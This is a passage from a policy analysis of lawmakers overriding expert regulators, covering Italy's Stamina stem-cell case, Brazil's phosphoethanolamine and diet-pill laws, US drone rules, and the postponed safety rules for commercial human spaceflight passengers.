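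The Turin criminal case ended the infusions. Prosecutors had accused Vannoni and 12 others of offenses including criminal conspiracy, aggravated fraud and giving patients dangerous medicines. In August 2014 a Turin judge ordered the police to seize the cells and materials in Brescia. Vannoni accepted a plea bargain in 2015 with a suspended sentence of one year and ten months. Police arrested him again in 2017, after he resumed the treatment in Georgia, and he died in 2019.

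The Senate inquiry concluded that the government and Parliament should have held to AIFA's position, and it urged Parliament to repeal the provisions on both the trial and existing patients. It also praised AIFA, though the agency's careless reply of August 2011 had helped Stamina get started. In January 2015 the minister signed a decree that replaced the 2006 rules and adopted many of the inquiry's proposals for tighter control, so AIFA emerged with its authority restored.

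### Italy's Constitutional Court and the limit on lawmakers

A judge in Taranto asked the Constitutional Court whether the law could let some patients have the cells but refuse others who were just as sick, only because they had applied after a certain date.

In *Sentenza 274/2014* (2014), Italy's Corte costituzionale rejected the challenge. It repeated a principle from 2002 that a legislature may not decide the merits of a treatment by political discretion alone but must rely on scientific evidence assessed by the competent technical bodies. Parliament had partly departed from this principle, but the court tolerated the departure because Parliament wanted to avoid interrupting treatment that judges had already ordered or interfering with their orders. The court considered it unreasonable to extend the exception to everyone.

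The European Court of Human Rights' *A properly reasoned refusal by the courts to authorise access* (2014) similarly reports that the Italian courts' refusal to let a woman with a degenerative brain disease have the treatment was neither arbitrary nor discriminatory. Her father had brought the case.

These rulings contained the Italian law without striking it down. Brazil's Supreme Court went further.

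### The Brazilian "cancer pill"

Phosphoethanolamine is made by the body and used to build cell membranes. Gilberto Chierice, a chemist at the University of São Paulo, worked out a way to synthesize it and came to believe that it treated cancer. For about two decades, his laboratory gave patients free capsules without a proper clinical trial or approval from ANVISA, Brazil's health regulator. In 2014 the university stopped the distribution because nobody had registered the substance as a medicine.

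Patients sued the university. In October 2015 Edson Fachin, a Supreme Court justice, ordered it to supply the capsules to one of them, and thousands of similar orders followed from lower courts. The university had only a chemistry laboratory to make them in and could not meet the demand. Meanwhile, the federal government paid for tests. By March 2016 chemists had found that phosphoethanolamine made up only about a third of the capsules' contents, and the compound had shown no useful effect on cancer cells in the laboratory.

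The Supreme Court's president, Ricardo Lewandowski, suspended the orders against the university in early April, except for the supply of remaining stock. Congress had already passed its bill in March. The sponsors included Jair Bolsonaro, a deputy who later became president. President Dilma Rousseff signed the bill as Law 13.269 on April 13, four days before the lower house voted to impeach her.

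The law let anyone diagnosed with a malignant tumor use phosphoethanolamine after signing a consent form. Patients did not have to be terminally ill or to have tried other treatments, so people with early, curable cancers also qualified. Licensed producers could make and distribute the substance without registering it with ANVISA while clinical studies were under way.

### May a legislature approve a medicine?

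The Brazilian Medical Association challenged the law in action ADI 5501. On May 19, 2016, five weeks after Rousseff signed it, the Supreme Court suspended the law by six votes to four.

Congress had made the rule that medicines need registration by ordinary statute, so it could arguably make an exception in the same way. The majority therefore had to find a limit in the constitution itself, and its members found two.

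Justice Marco Aurélio Mello, who led the majority, began with the constitutional right to health. Brazilians usually invoke this right to demand treatment, but he argued that it also obliges the state to ensure that medicines are safe and effective. Congress, he argued, had failed in this duty by releasing a drug without scientific review.

Justice Luís Roberto Barroso added a separation-of-powers argument. He reasoned that deciding whether a substance is safe and effective is a technical act that belongs to the executive, and that Congress had substituted its political judgment for ANVISA's technical one. Congress may still write the general rules for approving medicines, and may presumably loosen them, but it may not approve a particular product itself.

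Fachin and three other justices, Rosa Weber, Dias Toffoli and Gilmar Mendes, would have kept part of the law but limited it to terminally ill patients. Fachin argued that Congress could make exceptions because ANVISA did not have exclusive power to decide which substances people may use. He gave more weight to freedom of choice, and less to the danger of an untested drug, when a patient had no treatment left.

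The dissenters' version would have removed the law's worst feature, the risk of drawing people away from treatments that work. Doctors often cannot say with confidence who is terminal, though, and the capsules were so poor in quality that even dying patients could not know what they were choosing. But the majority's rule is very strict. If an agency were unreasonably slow to approve a good drug, Barroso's argument would seem to prevent Congress from approving it directly, however strong the evidence.

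In May 2019 the court dealt with part of that problem for patients who sue, ruling that judges may not force the state to supply experimental medicines. Judges may order an unregistered drug only in exceptional cases, chiefly where ANVISA has taken unreasonably long to decide on an application, respected foreign agencies have registered the drug, and Brazil has no substitute.

In October 2020 the court annulled Law 13.269 permanently, again by a majority.

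### The trial

The São Paulo state cancer institute began a trial of phosphoethanolamine in July 2016. The researchers planned to enroll patients in ten groups by tumor type and to expand any group in which enough patients responded, up to about 1,000 patients in total. They treated 72. Of the 59 they reassessed, one responded, a melanoma patient whose tumors shrank substantially. The institute stopped enrolling patients in March 2017.

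The trial had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the capsules slowed the disease slightly. But supporters had promised much more than that, and only one of the 59 patients responded. If the law had stayed in force, many people would probably have kept taking the capsules and had less reason to join a trial that might have shown the drug didn't work.

### Diet pills and a second answer

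Congress overrode ANVISA again in 2017, this time on appetite suppressants that doctors had prescribed for decades. In 2011 the agency had banned three that are related to amphetamines (amfepramone, fenproporex and mazindol) because it judged that their risks to the heart and mind outweighed the weak evidence that they worked. It allowed a fourth, sibutramine, under tighter controls. Congress canceled the agency's rule in 2014, and ANVISA replaced it with one that let the banned drugs return if manufacturers registered them with fresh evidence. Law 13.454 of June 2017, whose operative part was a single sentence, then authorized the production, sale and use of all four on prescription.

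A union confederation of health workers challenged the law, and in October 2021 the Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to three. Justice Kassio Nunes Marques, who would have upheld it, thought Congress could legitimately make this choice about familiar drugs available only through a doctor.

Fachin, who had led the dissent in 2016, wrote the prevailing opinion. He allowed that a legislature could authorize a medicine, but only if the law protected health as well as the agency's process would, by specifying such things as the product's form, storage, shelf life and maximum dose. Congress had specified almost none of these. The court held that a law may not exempt appetite suppressants from registration and the health authorities' other controls.

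Fachin's test seems better than Barroso's. In principle it lets elected lawmakers make the final decision, but it requires them to do the work that justifies an agency's decision. In practice the two tests will usually lead to the same result, because a legislature that had to set doses and storage conditions would need an expert body to advise it.

### Trials, panels and constitutional judges

The Italian and Brazilian checks served different purposes. Brazil's Supreme Court acted faster and more completely than the Italian checks, stopping an unsafe law within weeks, before many patients could have used it. By 2021 it had also set a limit on later laws. But a ruling on who may approve a medicine does not show whether the medicine works. Brazil learned whether the drug worked from the São Paulo trial, which could have gone ahead without Law 13.269.

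Italy's trial requirement was slower and let existing patients continue treatment, but it made the dispute turn on evidence again. Vannoni could no longer just complain that the authorities would not test his method. He had to submit it for testing, and two panels found it unfit for a trial. Legislators who had promised the families a fair hearing could then stop without admitting that AIFA had been right. This depended on the lower house having removed open access, because a trial alongside unrestricted use would have been much less likely to end the dispute.

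In both countries, judges caused much of the trouble, and other judges later contained it. The courts ruled differently partly because of what each had before it. A local judge in an urgent hearing sees one sick child and a hospital's lawyer, and refusing the treatment seems to benefit nobody. A constitutional court hears from the government or medical associations, and has to consider what happens if everyone gets the same answer.

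Few other countries could copy Brazil's check exactly, because it rests on a constitutional right to health. The US Constitution contains no such right, so an American court would have little basis to strike down an act of Congress that authorised a single untested drug. Any legislature can copy Italy's check by requiring a trial, disclosure of the method and an independent panel in the law that overrides the agency.

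## Drones: exemptions, waivers and a ban on rules for hobbyists

In 2012 Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) different instructions for commercial and hobby drones. Section 333 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act required the government to decide, case by case, which commercial drones could fly safely without the certification that ordinary aircraft need. Section 336 barred the FAA from making rules for hobbyists' model aircraft, a category that soon included most drones in the country.

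The two provisions dealt with the same technology and the same agency at the same time, so they can be compared more closely than most overrides. The comparison is still imperfect because companies needed permission to fly at all, while hobbyists had been flying model aircraft freely for decades.

### The ban and the registration rule

Section 336 made the FAA's practice of not regulating hobbyists a legal requirement. Since 1981 the agency had given model aircraft flyers only voluntary advice, and when it announced mandatory rules for commercial drones in 2007, it did not apply them to hobbyists. The act provided that the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". To qualify, hobbyists had to fly only for recreation, keep the aircraft in sight, follow the safety guidelines of a national hobby organization, give way to manned aircraft and notify any airport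 within five miles. The FAA could still take action against a flyer who endangered other aircraft.

These terms suited the clubs. The largest hobby organization, the Academy of Model Aeronautics, had its own safety code and nearly 195,000 members by 2017. But by then a much larger public was buying cheap camera drones that took little skill to fly, and many of these buyers had never heard of the academy.

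The FAA responded in December 2015 with a rule requiring owners of small drones, including hobbyists, to register. They had to give their names and addresses, pay $5 and mark their drones with an identification number. Those who failed to register risked fines and up to three years in prison.

John Taylor, a hobbyist in the Washington area, represented himself in a federal appeals court and won. The FAA argued that older laws already required owners to register every aircraft, and that it was only ending its practice of not applying this requirement to model aircraft. At the hearing, Judge Harry Edwards told the agency's lawyer, "You're just making stuff up," according to *Evolution of UAS policy in the wake of Taylor v. Huerta* (Wallace and Loffi, 2017).

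On May 19, 2017, in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, Judge Brett Kavanaugh (2017) wrote for a unanimous court that the registration scheme, with its new fees, duties and penalties, was a rule about model aircraft. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," he added. He accepted that registration might well help safety, but thought that only Congress could change the law. The court did not decide whether the ban also covered flight restrictions around Washington, because Taylor had challenged them too late.

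In the interlock case, Congress barred the agency from requiring specific devices, but the agency could still require other belt reminders. Section 336 prohibited any rule about model aircraft, so it blocked a $5 registration form just as it would have blocked a much stricter rule, such as requiring a pilot's license.

### Congress changes its mind

Four days after the ruling, the FAA's database held 836,577 registered drone operators, of whom 764,830, or 91 percent, were hobbyists. The ruling probably freed far fewer hobbyists than that from registering. Rupprecht Law, the firm of a lawyer who worked on Taylor's side, pointed out that section 336 protected only people who flew under a hobby organization's guidelines. Everyone else flying for fun came under the FAA's general rules for small drones, which also required registration. The academy's membership equaled only about a quarter of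 the number of registered hobbyists.

In July 2018 the same appeals court rejected another challenge by Taylor and confirmed that the FAA could apply its small drone rules to hobbyists outside the protected group, according to Justia's *Taylor v. FAA* (2018). By then the agency had offered to refund registration fees and delete registrants' records. Casual flyers would have had trouble knowing whether they still had to register.

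The drone industry mostly wanted registration back. The main trade association and the manufacturer DJI both defended it, as did an association of helicopter operators, whose members fly at the same low altitudes as drones. The Academy of Model Aeronautics welcomed the ruling and argued that a program run by hobbyists worked better than a federal one. Companies that hoped to deliver packages presumably worried that one careless hobbyist could turn the public against all drones.

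On December 12, 2017, less than seven months after the ruling, Congress restored the registration rule as the FAA had written it, through the annual defense authorization act. It repealed Section 336 in a new aviation act in October 2018. The replacement provision still exempts recreational flyers from most of the commercial rules, but they must register, pass a short knowledge test and get permission to fly in controlled airspace. It also expressly lets the FAA make rules about registering and remotely identifying hobbyists' drones. Since 2021 the agency has had a rule requiring most drones to broadcast their identity and location, which it could not have applied to protected hobbyists under the 2012 ban.

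### Near misses and sighting reports

It is hard to show that the ban made the sky more dangerous. Pilots and members of the public reported 1,177 drone sightings to the FAA between December 21, 2015, when the registry opened, and August 18, 2016, or about five a day. But the FAA acknowledged that it never used the registry during that time to identify an operator for enforcement. Wallace and Loffi reasoned that the people most likely to fly dangerously were the least likely to register. Rupprecht Law noted that nobody checked the names and addresses people entered. Losing the registry for seven months therefore probably did little harm.

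The sighting reports are weak evidence of how many near misses happen. AVweb's *FAA Needs Better Drone-Safety Plans* describes a review by GAO, the federal audit agency, which found more than 6,000 reports since 2014. FAA officials told GAO that radar often doesn't record small drones and that pilots have trouble identifying them definitively. A report therefore shows only that someone believed a drone was nearby. The object may have been a bird or a balloon, and even a real drone may have been a safe distance away.

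The reports can help the FAA see where pilots are worried, such as around a particular airport. They can't show the risk per flight, because nobody counts hobbyists' flights, and they rarely show whether the operator was a hobbyist or a company. A rising total might mean more reckless flying, more drones in the air or more pilots who know where to send a report. GAO concluded that these limits made it harder for the FAA to assess the safety of small drones.

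In September 2017, while the registration rule was void, a hobbyist's drone hit an Army helicopter near Staten Island, New York. The helicopter landed safely with a damaged rotor blade. Investigators found that the hobbyist had been flying the drone far out of his sight, so section 336 did not protect the flight. They traced him through a serial number on the wreckage and the manufacturer's sales records. A registration number would have given them another way to find him, but there is no reason to think it would have prevented the crash.

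The ban more clearly hurt the FAA's standing. Wallace and Loffi wrote that the defeat had damaged the agency's credibility with an industry already frustrated by its slowness. They also linked weak federal enforcement to the spread of local drone laws, which at least 133 localities in 31 states had passed by 2017. Many of those laws must have predated the ruling, so the ban explains only part of the trend. Within days of the ruling, two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a bill to leave more drone questions to state and local governments.

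### From exemptions to a general rule

Companies' drones had no rules of their own, so they had to obey the rules for all aircraft. They could not comply with many of these, which were written for aircraft with a pilot on board. For instance, a drone has no cockpit in which to display its certificates. Section 333 let the government lift such requirements after considering whether a particular drone was a hazard, given its size, weight and speed and how close it would fly to airports and crowds. If officials weren't satisfied, they could refuse or attach conditions.

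The FAA issued the first approval under section 333 in 2014. Companies had thousands by 2016, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Parts 108 and 146*, an article promoting a company that sells drone traffic software. The process was slow enough that some commercial operators ignored it and flew illegally, according to Wallace and Loffi, and the agency brought only a few enforcement cases.

In June 2016 the FAA replaced most of this casework with a general rule, Part 107. It allows commercial flights without individual approval by drones weighing less than 55 pounds, as long as the operator can see the drone and gives way to all other aircraft. In 2021 the agency began allowing routine flights at night and over people. Congress renewed the section 333 power in a similar form in 2018, and the FAA has used it for operations that Part 107 doesn't cover. The agency counted more than 2,000 agricultural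 drone operators by 2025.

The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) describes this as a "crawl-walk-run approach", in which small early operations supplied data for later rules. The agency is praising its own record, but the dates fit its account. The exemptions may not have been necessary to get the rule, though, because the 2012 act also required the FAA to open the airspace to civil drones by September 30, 2015, so the agency would have had to write something like Part 107 anyway. Section 333 certainly let companies fly legally, on the agency's conditions, while it worked on the rule.

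### Flying beyond the operator's sight

Part 107 requires operators to keep the drone in sight, which rules out most deliveries and long inspections of pipelines or power lines. An operator who wants to fly farther can apply for a waiver of that rule but has to explain how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft.

Approvals for drone flights beyond the operator's sight rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023, according to an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general (McNabb, 2025, *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain*). The total includes approvals through exemptions and air carrier certificates as well as waivers (Unmanned Airspace, *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*).

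GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) gives a much smaller figure of just over 1,000 waivers approved by December 2025. The two totals must count different things. The audit also cites a forecast of more than a million approvals by 2027, or about one for every commercial drone in the country, so its figures probably count individual operations, not operators. Approvals have grown, but 26,870 doesn't mean that tens of thousands of companies have won approval.

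From 2020 to 2024, participants in the first phase of BEYOND, an FAA program meant to help replace waivers with standard rules, made 70,563 flights. Of these, 48,383 went beyond the operator's sight, but fewer than 763 of those had no visual observer, a person posted to watch the sky. The program therefore gave the FAA little experience with the kind of flight that a delivery company would need to make money.

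The FAA's records were also unreliable. They showed one operator using observers when the operator said it had flown without them. The inspector general concluded that the agency was not using comprehensive data in its rule-making, and the FAA accepted all seven of the audit's recommendations. In August 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation said that the program had generated "critical real-world operational and safety data" for the coming rule. The audit is better evidence of how the FAA was using the data in 2025, though the agency may have improved since.

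### Why the ban failed

Section 333 worked better than Section 336 because it let the FAA decide what was safe as it learned. The agency could begin with low-risk flights, change its conditions and write a general rule once exemption requests became routine. Section 336 barred the FAA from making rules for hobbyists in 2012, before most of the drones it would cover existed, so the agency had no lawful way to respond when a new kind of user appeared.

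The hobbyists nevertheless had a good argument. Wallace and Loffi did not regard the academy's members as a serious threat, and a federal rule aimed at strangers with camera drones would have burdened club flyers for little gain. Congress recognized this in 2018 by keeping a special category for recreational flyers. In 2012 it could have protected them by barring only certain rules, such as requirements for pilot licenses or airworthiness certificates, or by having the ban expire after a few years so that Congress had to reconsider it.

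Congress restored drone registration within months, partly because the regulated industry wanted it. A similar fix would be harder in many other fields. Where companies benefit from a ban on rules, an agency that loses in court may wait much longer for Congress to act.

### Waivers in place of exemptions

By the early 2020s, drone companies complained mainly about procedure. To get an exemption, an applicant had to show that the flight was safe and would benefit the public as a whole. The FAA then published the request and invited comments. It advises applicants to file at least 120 days before they need the exemption.

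Section 927 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 lets the agency grant a waiver instead, even from regulations that don't provide for waivers. The Commercial Drone Alliance, an industry group, was a leading advocate of the clause, according to *FAA implements section 927 waiver process for certain drone operations* by Hogan Lovells, the group's law firm. On April 1, 2026, the FAA explained in *Implementing Section 927 Waiver Process for Certain Unmanned Aircraft Operations* how it would use the power.

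| | Exemption | Section 927 waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | No adverse effect on safety, or safety equal to that under the rule | The same |
| Safety analysis by the FAA | Full | Identical |
| Applicant must show a benefit to the public | Yes | No |
| Public notice and comment | Yes | No |

The FAA limits the shorter route, a waiver, to certain cases. It will consider one for flights that hardly affect anybody else, such as tests in a closed area, and for rare but valuable uses such as disaster relief. It may also consider one for new technologies, new kinds of operation, and cases where the waiver would itself improve safety, for example by giving a crew more time to rehearse before a concert with a fixed date. Applicants have to choose one route, and the agency can send waiver applicants to the exemption process at any point.

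Losing the comment stage matters most to people who share the air with drones. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA to start issuing section 927 waivers as parallel alternative* objects to the waivers on the grounds that the exemption process requires the FAA to consider every comment before it sets a precedent. The association represents crop-spraying pilots, who fly low and may know about hazards that neither the applicant nor the agency has noticed. They also compete with spraying drones for business.

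The FAA replies that comments often add nothing to a short test and may come too early to be useful for a technology that is still changing. That is persuasive for a test site but less so for new kinds of operation in shared airspace, where the agency has no precedent to rely on. It can ask the affected pilots anyway, and it would be wise to. Even so, section 927 is a mild override, because Congress removed a procedural step and a public-benefit requirement, and the FAA can refuse any flight it considers unsafe.

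### A deadline for Part 108

Even a fast waiver system handles one applicant at a time. The same 2024 act tried to end this case-by-case approach for flights beyond the operator's sight. Section 930, now part of the U.S. Code's *Beyond visual line of sight operations for unmanned aircraft systems*, gave the FAA four months to propose a general rule, known as Part 108, and 16 months after publishing the proposal to finish it.

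Besides setting dates, Congress limited what the FAA can require. The new system "shall not require" type certification, the full design review that airliners go through, although the FAA may offer it as an option. The rest of the section mostly lists subjects that the rule must cover and leaves the decisions to the FAA, including how much risk is acceptable.

The proposal was due in September 2024. In October the leaders of both parties on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2024) complained to the FAA and its parent department that the date had passed, and called the system of individual waivers unsustainable. In June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to the trade site DroneXL, set February 1, 2026, as the date for a final rule. The FAA published its proposal on August 7, 2025, two months after the order and nearly eleven months after the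 statutory deadline. The timing suggests that the president's order did more than the statutory deadline to prompt the proposal, though the agency had clearly been working on the rule for some time.

*Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025) explains that the proposal would allow drones of up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, to fly up to 400 feet above the ground. Companies would get continuing approval for a type of operation and would no longer need a waiver for each operation. The company, rather than an individual pilot, would be mainly responsible for safe flying.

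### Which aircraft must give way

Under Part 107 a drone yields to every other aircraft. The proposal would instead require manned aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to drones in some places. Many aircraft carry a transmitter called ADS-B Out, which sends their GPS location about once a second, and a drone can pick up the signal with a light receiver. Aircraft that don't broadcast are much harder to detect, because the drone or its operator needs cameras, microphones or ground radar, and extra equipment on board adds weight.

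The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice reopening the debate, describes when drones would have to yield to other aircraft. They would still yield to any aircraft that was broadcasting its position or taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, and would also yield in the busy airspace around larger airports and over the most densely populated areas. Otherwise, an aircraft not broadcasting its position would have to give way to the drone. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal dealt with right of way.

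The case for the change is that a transmitter on the manned aircraft prevents collisions more cheaply and reliably than sensors on every drone. Many commenters wanted the FAA to require transmitters at low altitude, and some thought this was the only workable solution. The agency had considered requiring them below 500 feet but decided that the cost to pilots was too high. Giving drones priority over aircraft without transmitters would encourage those pilots to buy one without requiring it.

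The case against making aircraft without transmitters give way to drones is stronger. A pilot can't give way to a small drone that he can't see. Federal rules excuse many low-flying aircraft from carrying transmitters, including gliders and balloons built without an electrical system, and crop dusters that stay out of controlled airspace. Congress had told the FAA to consider the limited maneuverability of hot air balloons. Under the exceptions listed, a balloon without a transmitter drifting over farmland would have to avoid a drone, though it can barely steer. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, wants to keep the existing rules, which generally give priority to less maneuverable aircraft, and to require drones to detect all other aircraft.

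GAO found that most approved waivers relied on receiving ADS-B signals, so years of waivers have provided far more experience of avoiding aircraft that broadcast than of avoiding those that don't. Some pilots' groups told GAO that the safest arrangement for now would be an ADS-B receiver plus a camera, acoustic sensor or radar.

Some drone operators dislike the proposal too. DroneXL reports that Pilot Institute, a training company, warned that ending Part 107 waivers for these flights could ground small businesses that have flown safely under manual control for years. So a general rule written around automated delivery fleets might expand access for large companies while reducing it for some existing users.

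In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on right of way and position broadcasting for 14 days and refused a request for more time (AVweb, *FAA Declines Extension for Part 108 Comment Period*). The date the president had set for the final rule passed during those two weeks. The agency sent the rule to the White House for review on July 10. It was still there on December 3 (Ryan 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*) and on December 8, the day after the statutory deadline (Ryan 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

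| Deadline | Who set it | What was due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2015 | Congress, in the 2012 act | Opening the airspace to civil drones | General rule for small drones in June 2016 |
| September 2024 | Congress, in the 2024 act | Proposed rule on flight beyond sight | Published August 7, 2025 |
| February 1, 2026 | President, by executive order | Final rule | Missed |
| December 7, 2026 | Congress, in the 2024 act | Final rule | Still under review on December 8 |

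Section 930 sets no penalty for missing its deadlines. The second deadline ran from publication of the proposal, so by publishing late the FAA gained nearly eleven more months to finish the rule. A court can order an agency to carry out an overdue duty, but only if somebody sues. For the last five months the rule has been delayed at the White House, which had wanted it by February.

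## Commercial human spaceflight and the postponed passenger safety rules

In June 2004, SpaceShipOne made the first private flight to carry a person into space. Six months later, Congress passed an act that gave the government authority over the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft, and the Department of Transportation delegated that authority to the FAA. The same act barred the agency from making most of the rules it would need to protect those people. The ban was meant to last eight years so that companies could gain experience with new vehicles before regulators wrote rules. Supporters call it the "learning period".

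Congress has renewed this moratorium at least seven times, and it now runs until January 1, 2028, more than 23 years after the act. It is better designed than the ban on rules for model aircraft because it has an end date and lets the FAA respond to accidents.

### What the FAA may still require

Companies need an FAA license to launch or land a spacecraft, and to get one they must show that they won't endanger people and property not involved in the flight. GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2024) describes the requirements the agency added in 2006 for flights with people aboard. Crew members must train for emergencies. The cabin air must keep everyone alive and conscious, and someone must be able to detect smoke and put out a fire. The company must also test the vehicle in flight before carrying anyone.

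The legal purpose of these rules is to protect the public, not the people aboard, since a vehicle whose crew has passed out could come down on a town. Passengers also benefit because they breathe the same air as the crew, but this benefit shrinks as spacecraft become more automatic. New Shepard, the capsule in which Blue Origin takes tourists briefly into space, flies mostly by itself, so the FAA decided that the related crew qualification and training rules did not apply to it.

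Some passengers get extra protection because NASA, the US space agency, buys seats from the same company that flies them. NASA requires spacecraft that carry its astronauts to the International Space Station to have an estimated risk of losing the crew of no more than 1 in 270. SpaceX designed its Dragon capsule for NASA's crew program and has generally kept to NASA's standards on its other flights. The program doesn't cover the short suborbital trips that Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic sell.

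Passengers must also give written informed consent. The company has to tell them that they could die, that some hazards are unknown, and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. It must also give them the safety record of its type of vehicle and of human spaceflight overall. Passengers can ask questions before they sign, and they give up most legal claims against the company and the government. The FAA specifies what the company must disclose, so these rules are stricter than the Right to Try Act, which leaves the content of the consent form open.

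Finally, the FAA may restrict a design feature or operating practice that has killed or seriously injured someone, or has contributed to an event that nearly did. In Flying's *FAA Readies to Regulate Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*, the agency says it cannot regulate the safety of people on board "absent death, serious injury, or a close call". If its engineers notice a dangerous design before such an event, they can recommend a change but cannot require one unless the design also threatens the public.

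None of this applies in orbit, because the FAA's authority covers only launch and reentry. COMSTAC (2022), an industry panel that advised the agency, urged it to work with other agencies on a plan for regulating activities in orbit. In December 2023 the Biden administration proposed giving the FAA that power, but Congress did not enact the proposal.

### The SpaceShipTwo accident

On October 31, 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up over the California desert during a test flight by its builder, Scaled Composites, killing one pilot and seriously injuring the other. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the copilot had unlocked the movable tail too early, while the craft was still accelerating. The tail was meant to swing up later to slow the descent. Scaled had not guarded against the possibility that a single mistake could destroy the vehicle.

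The board also criticized the FAA for waiving requirements that Scaled analyze the hazards of pilot and software errors, without making sure that the precautions the agency accepted instead would work. FAA staff were also under pressure to decide on permits within 120 days.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), the board did not recommend new regulations. The FAA issued none, though this was the only accident that had allowed it to. The FAA already had the power to demand the missing analysis and had chosen not to use it, so the accident is weak evidence against the moratorium.

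### What sixty flights can show

No passenger or government astronaut has died on an American commercial spaceflight. That record is reassuring only if there have been enough flights that a dangerous vehicle would probably have had a fatal accident by now.

If every flight has the same chance, *p*, of killing someone, the chance of *n* flights in a row without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often treat a result as surprising if it had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. By that standard, *p* could be as high as about 3/*n* before *n* flights without a death became surprising. After 60 such flights, the risk could still be as high as 3/60, or one flight in 20.

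The FAA's *U.S. Human Space Flight Safety Record* (2025) gives flight counts up to December 20, 2025. The last column shows the highest risk per flight compatible with each record at the same 95 percent level. An exact calculation gives slightly lower figures than the 3/*n* shortcut when there are few flights, and it also works for records that include a fatal flight.

| Vehicle | Flights with people aboard | Fatal flights | Risk per flight could be as high as |
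|---|---|---|---|
| New Shepard (Blue Origin) | 16 | 0 | 17% |
| Dragon (SpaceX) | 18 | 0 | 15% |
| SpaceShipTwo (Virgin Galactic) | 20 | 1 | 22% |
| All commercial vehicles | 60 | 1 | 8% |

The total includes five flights by SpaceShipOne and one by Boeing's Starliner. The true risks are probably well below these limits, but the flight record isn't enough to determine how far below. The Space Shuttle flew 24 times before *Challenger* broke up, and NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1.5 percent.

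Showing from experience alone that a vehicle met NASA's limit of 1 in 270 would take about 810 flights without a death. Commercial companies made 27 flights with people aboard between January 2021 and June 2024, or about eight a year. At that rate, 810 flights would take roughly a century, even if every company flew the same vehicle. American airlines have fewer than 0.15 accidents per 100,000 scheduled flights, and showing that a spacecraft was as safe would take about two million flights.

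Neither the industry's clean record nor the 2014 crash therefore proves whether passengers are safe without rules. Regulators have to judge by other evidence, such as design reviews, ground tests and close calls. Close calls are especially useful because they happen more often than deaths. But companies are reluctant to share such data with competitors, and unlike airlines, they have no law that specifically protects safety information they give the government voluntarily.

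A short record also undermines informed consent, because a passenger can read every required disclosure and still have little idea whether the risk is 1 in 20 or 1 in 500. David's *report flags safety of commercial space travel* quotes two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, who similarly wrote that passengers and the public "may not have sufficient information" to assess the safety of these flights.

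On the other hand, few flights also mean few people at risk. Commercial vehicles had carried people on 244 individual trips by the end of 2025, including company pilots and NASA astronauts. An unsafe rocket can kill everyone aboard, but it can't cause anywhere near the thousands of deaths a year at stake in the interlock case.

### Seven renewals

The Congressional Research Service lists most of the laws that extended the moratorium:

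| Law | Passed | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act | December 2004 | 2012 |
| FAA Modernization and Reform Act | February 2012 | October 1, 2015 |
| Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act | November 2015 | October 1, 2023 |
| Stopgap spending law | Late 2023 | January 1, 2024 |
| Airport and Airway Extension Act of 2023, Part II | December 2023 | March 9, 2024 |
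| Airport and Airway Extension Act of 2024 | March 2024 | May 11, 2024 |
| FAA Reauthorization Act | May 2024 | January 1, 2025 |
| Defense authorization act for 2025 | December 2024 | January 1, 2028 |

The early renewals are easy to defend. Companies made only 15 flights with people aboard from 2004 through 2020, so passenger rules would have protected hardly anyone, and the FAA would have been writing them for vehicles still being designed. In 2012 it might well have based them on SpaceShipTwo, a winged craft released from an airplane in flight, and such rules could have suited Blue Origin's and SpaceX's capsules poorly.

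In 2015 Congress also required the FAA to report regularly on the industry's progress with voluntary safety standards, propose signs of readiness for regulation and plan the transition to it. It also required an independent assessment. Most of the FAA's reports were late. The signs of readiness were due in August 2016 and arrived in October 2017. An update of the transition plan was due in March 2022 and arrived in September 2023, two days before the moratorium was supposed to end.

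By then Congress had an independent RAND assessment, *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2023) by Ligor, Miller and colleagues, which recommended letting the moratorium expire on time and giving the FAA enough resources to regulate passenger safety. The FAA also reported that both it and the industry were ready for regulation.

Congress extended the moratorium anyway, mostly through laws on other subjects. Three short extensions kept it in force from October 2023 to May 2024. In *NSS and Space Frontier Foundation Support Space Legislation Bill H.R. 3965*, the National Space Society welcomed the next extension, to the end of 2024, because it would give Congress time to pass a longer one. The longer extension came in a 1,813-page defense bill, according to SpaceNews. Unlike the 2015 act, it required no new reports.

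As with spending riders, legislators had little chance to reject a single clause of a huge bill, so the sunset did little to force them to reconsider the moratorium. The sunset did prompt a serious study, but Congress did not have to explain why it disagreed with the study's recommendation to end the moratorium.

### The case for waiting

In 2023 COMSTAC reported that its human spaceflight members, including every American company then flying people, unanimously considered the learning period crucial. COMSTAC thought the industry would be ready for regulation once flights were routine and frequent, "which could take decades". William Gerstenmaier, a senior SpaceX executive, told the Senate that premature rules could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage" and slow improvements that would make flights safer.

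A rule that specified how a cabin must hold its pressure could force companies to keep using an old method after someone had invented a better one. The FAA tries to avoid this by writing performance-based rules, which set a required result and let each company decide how to achieve it. These rules are less likely to prevent improvements to a design, but officials still have to judge whether an unfamiliar design achieves the result.

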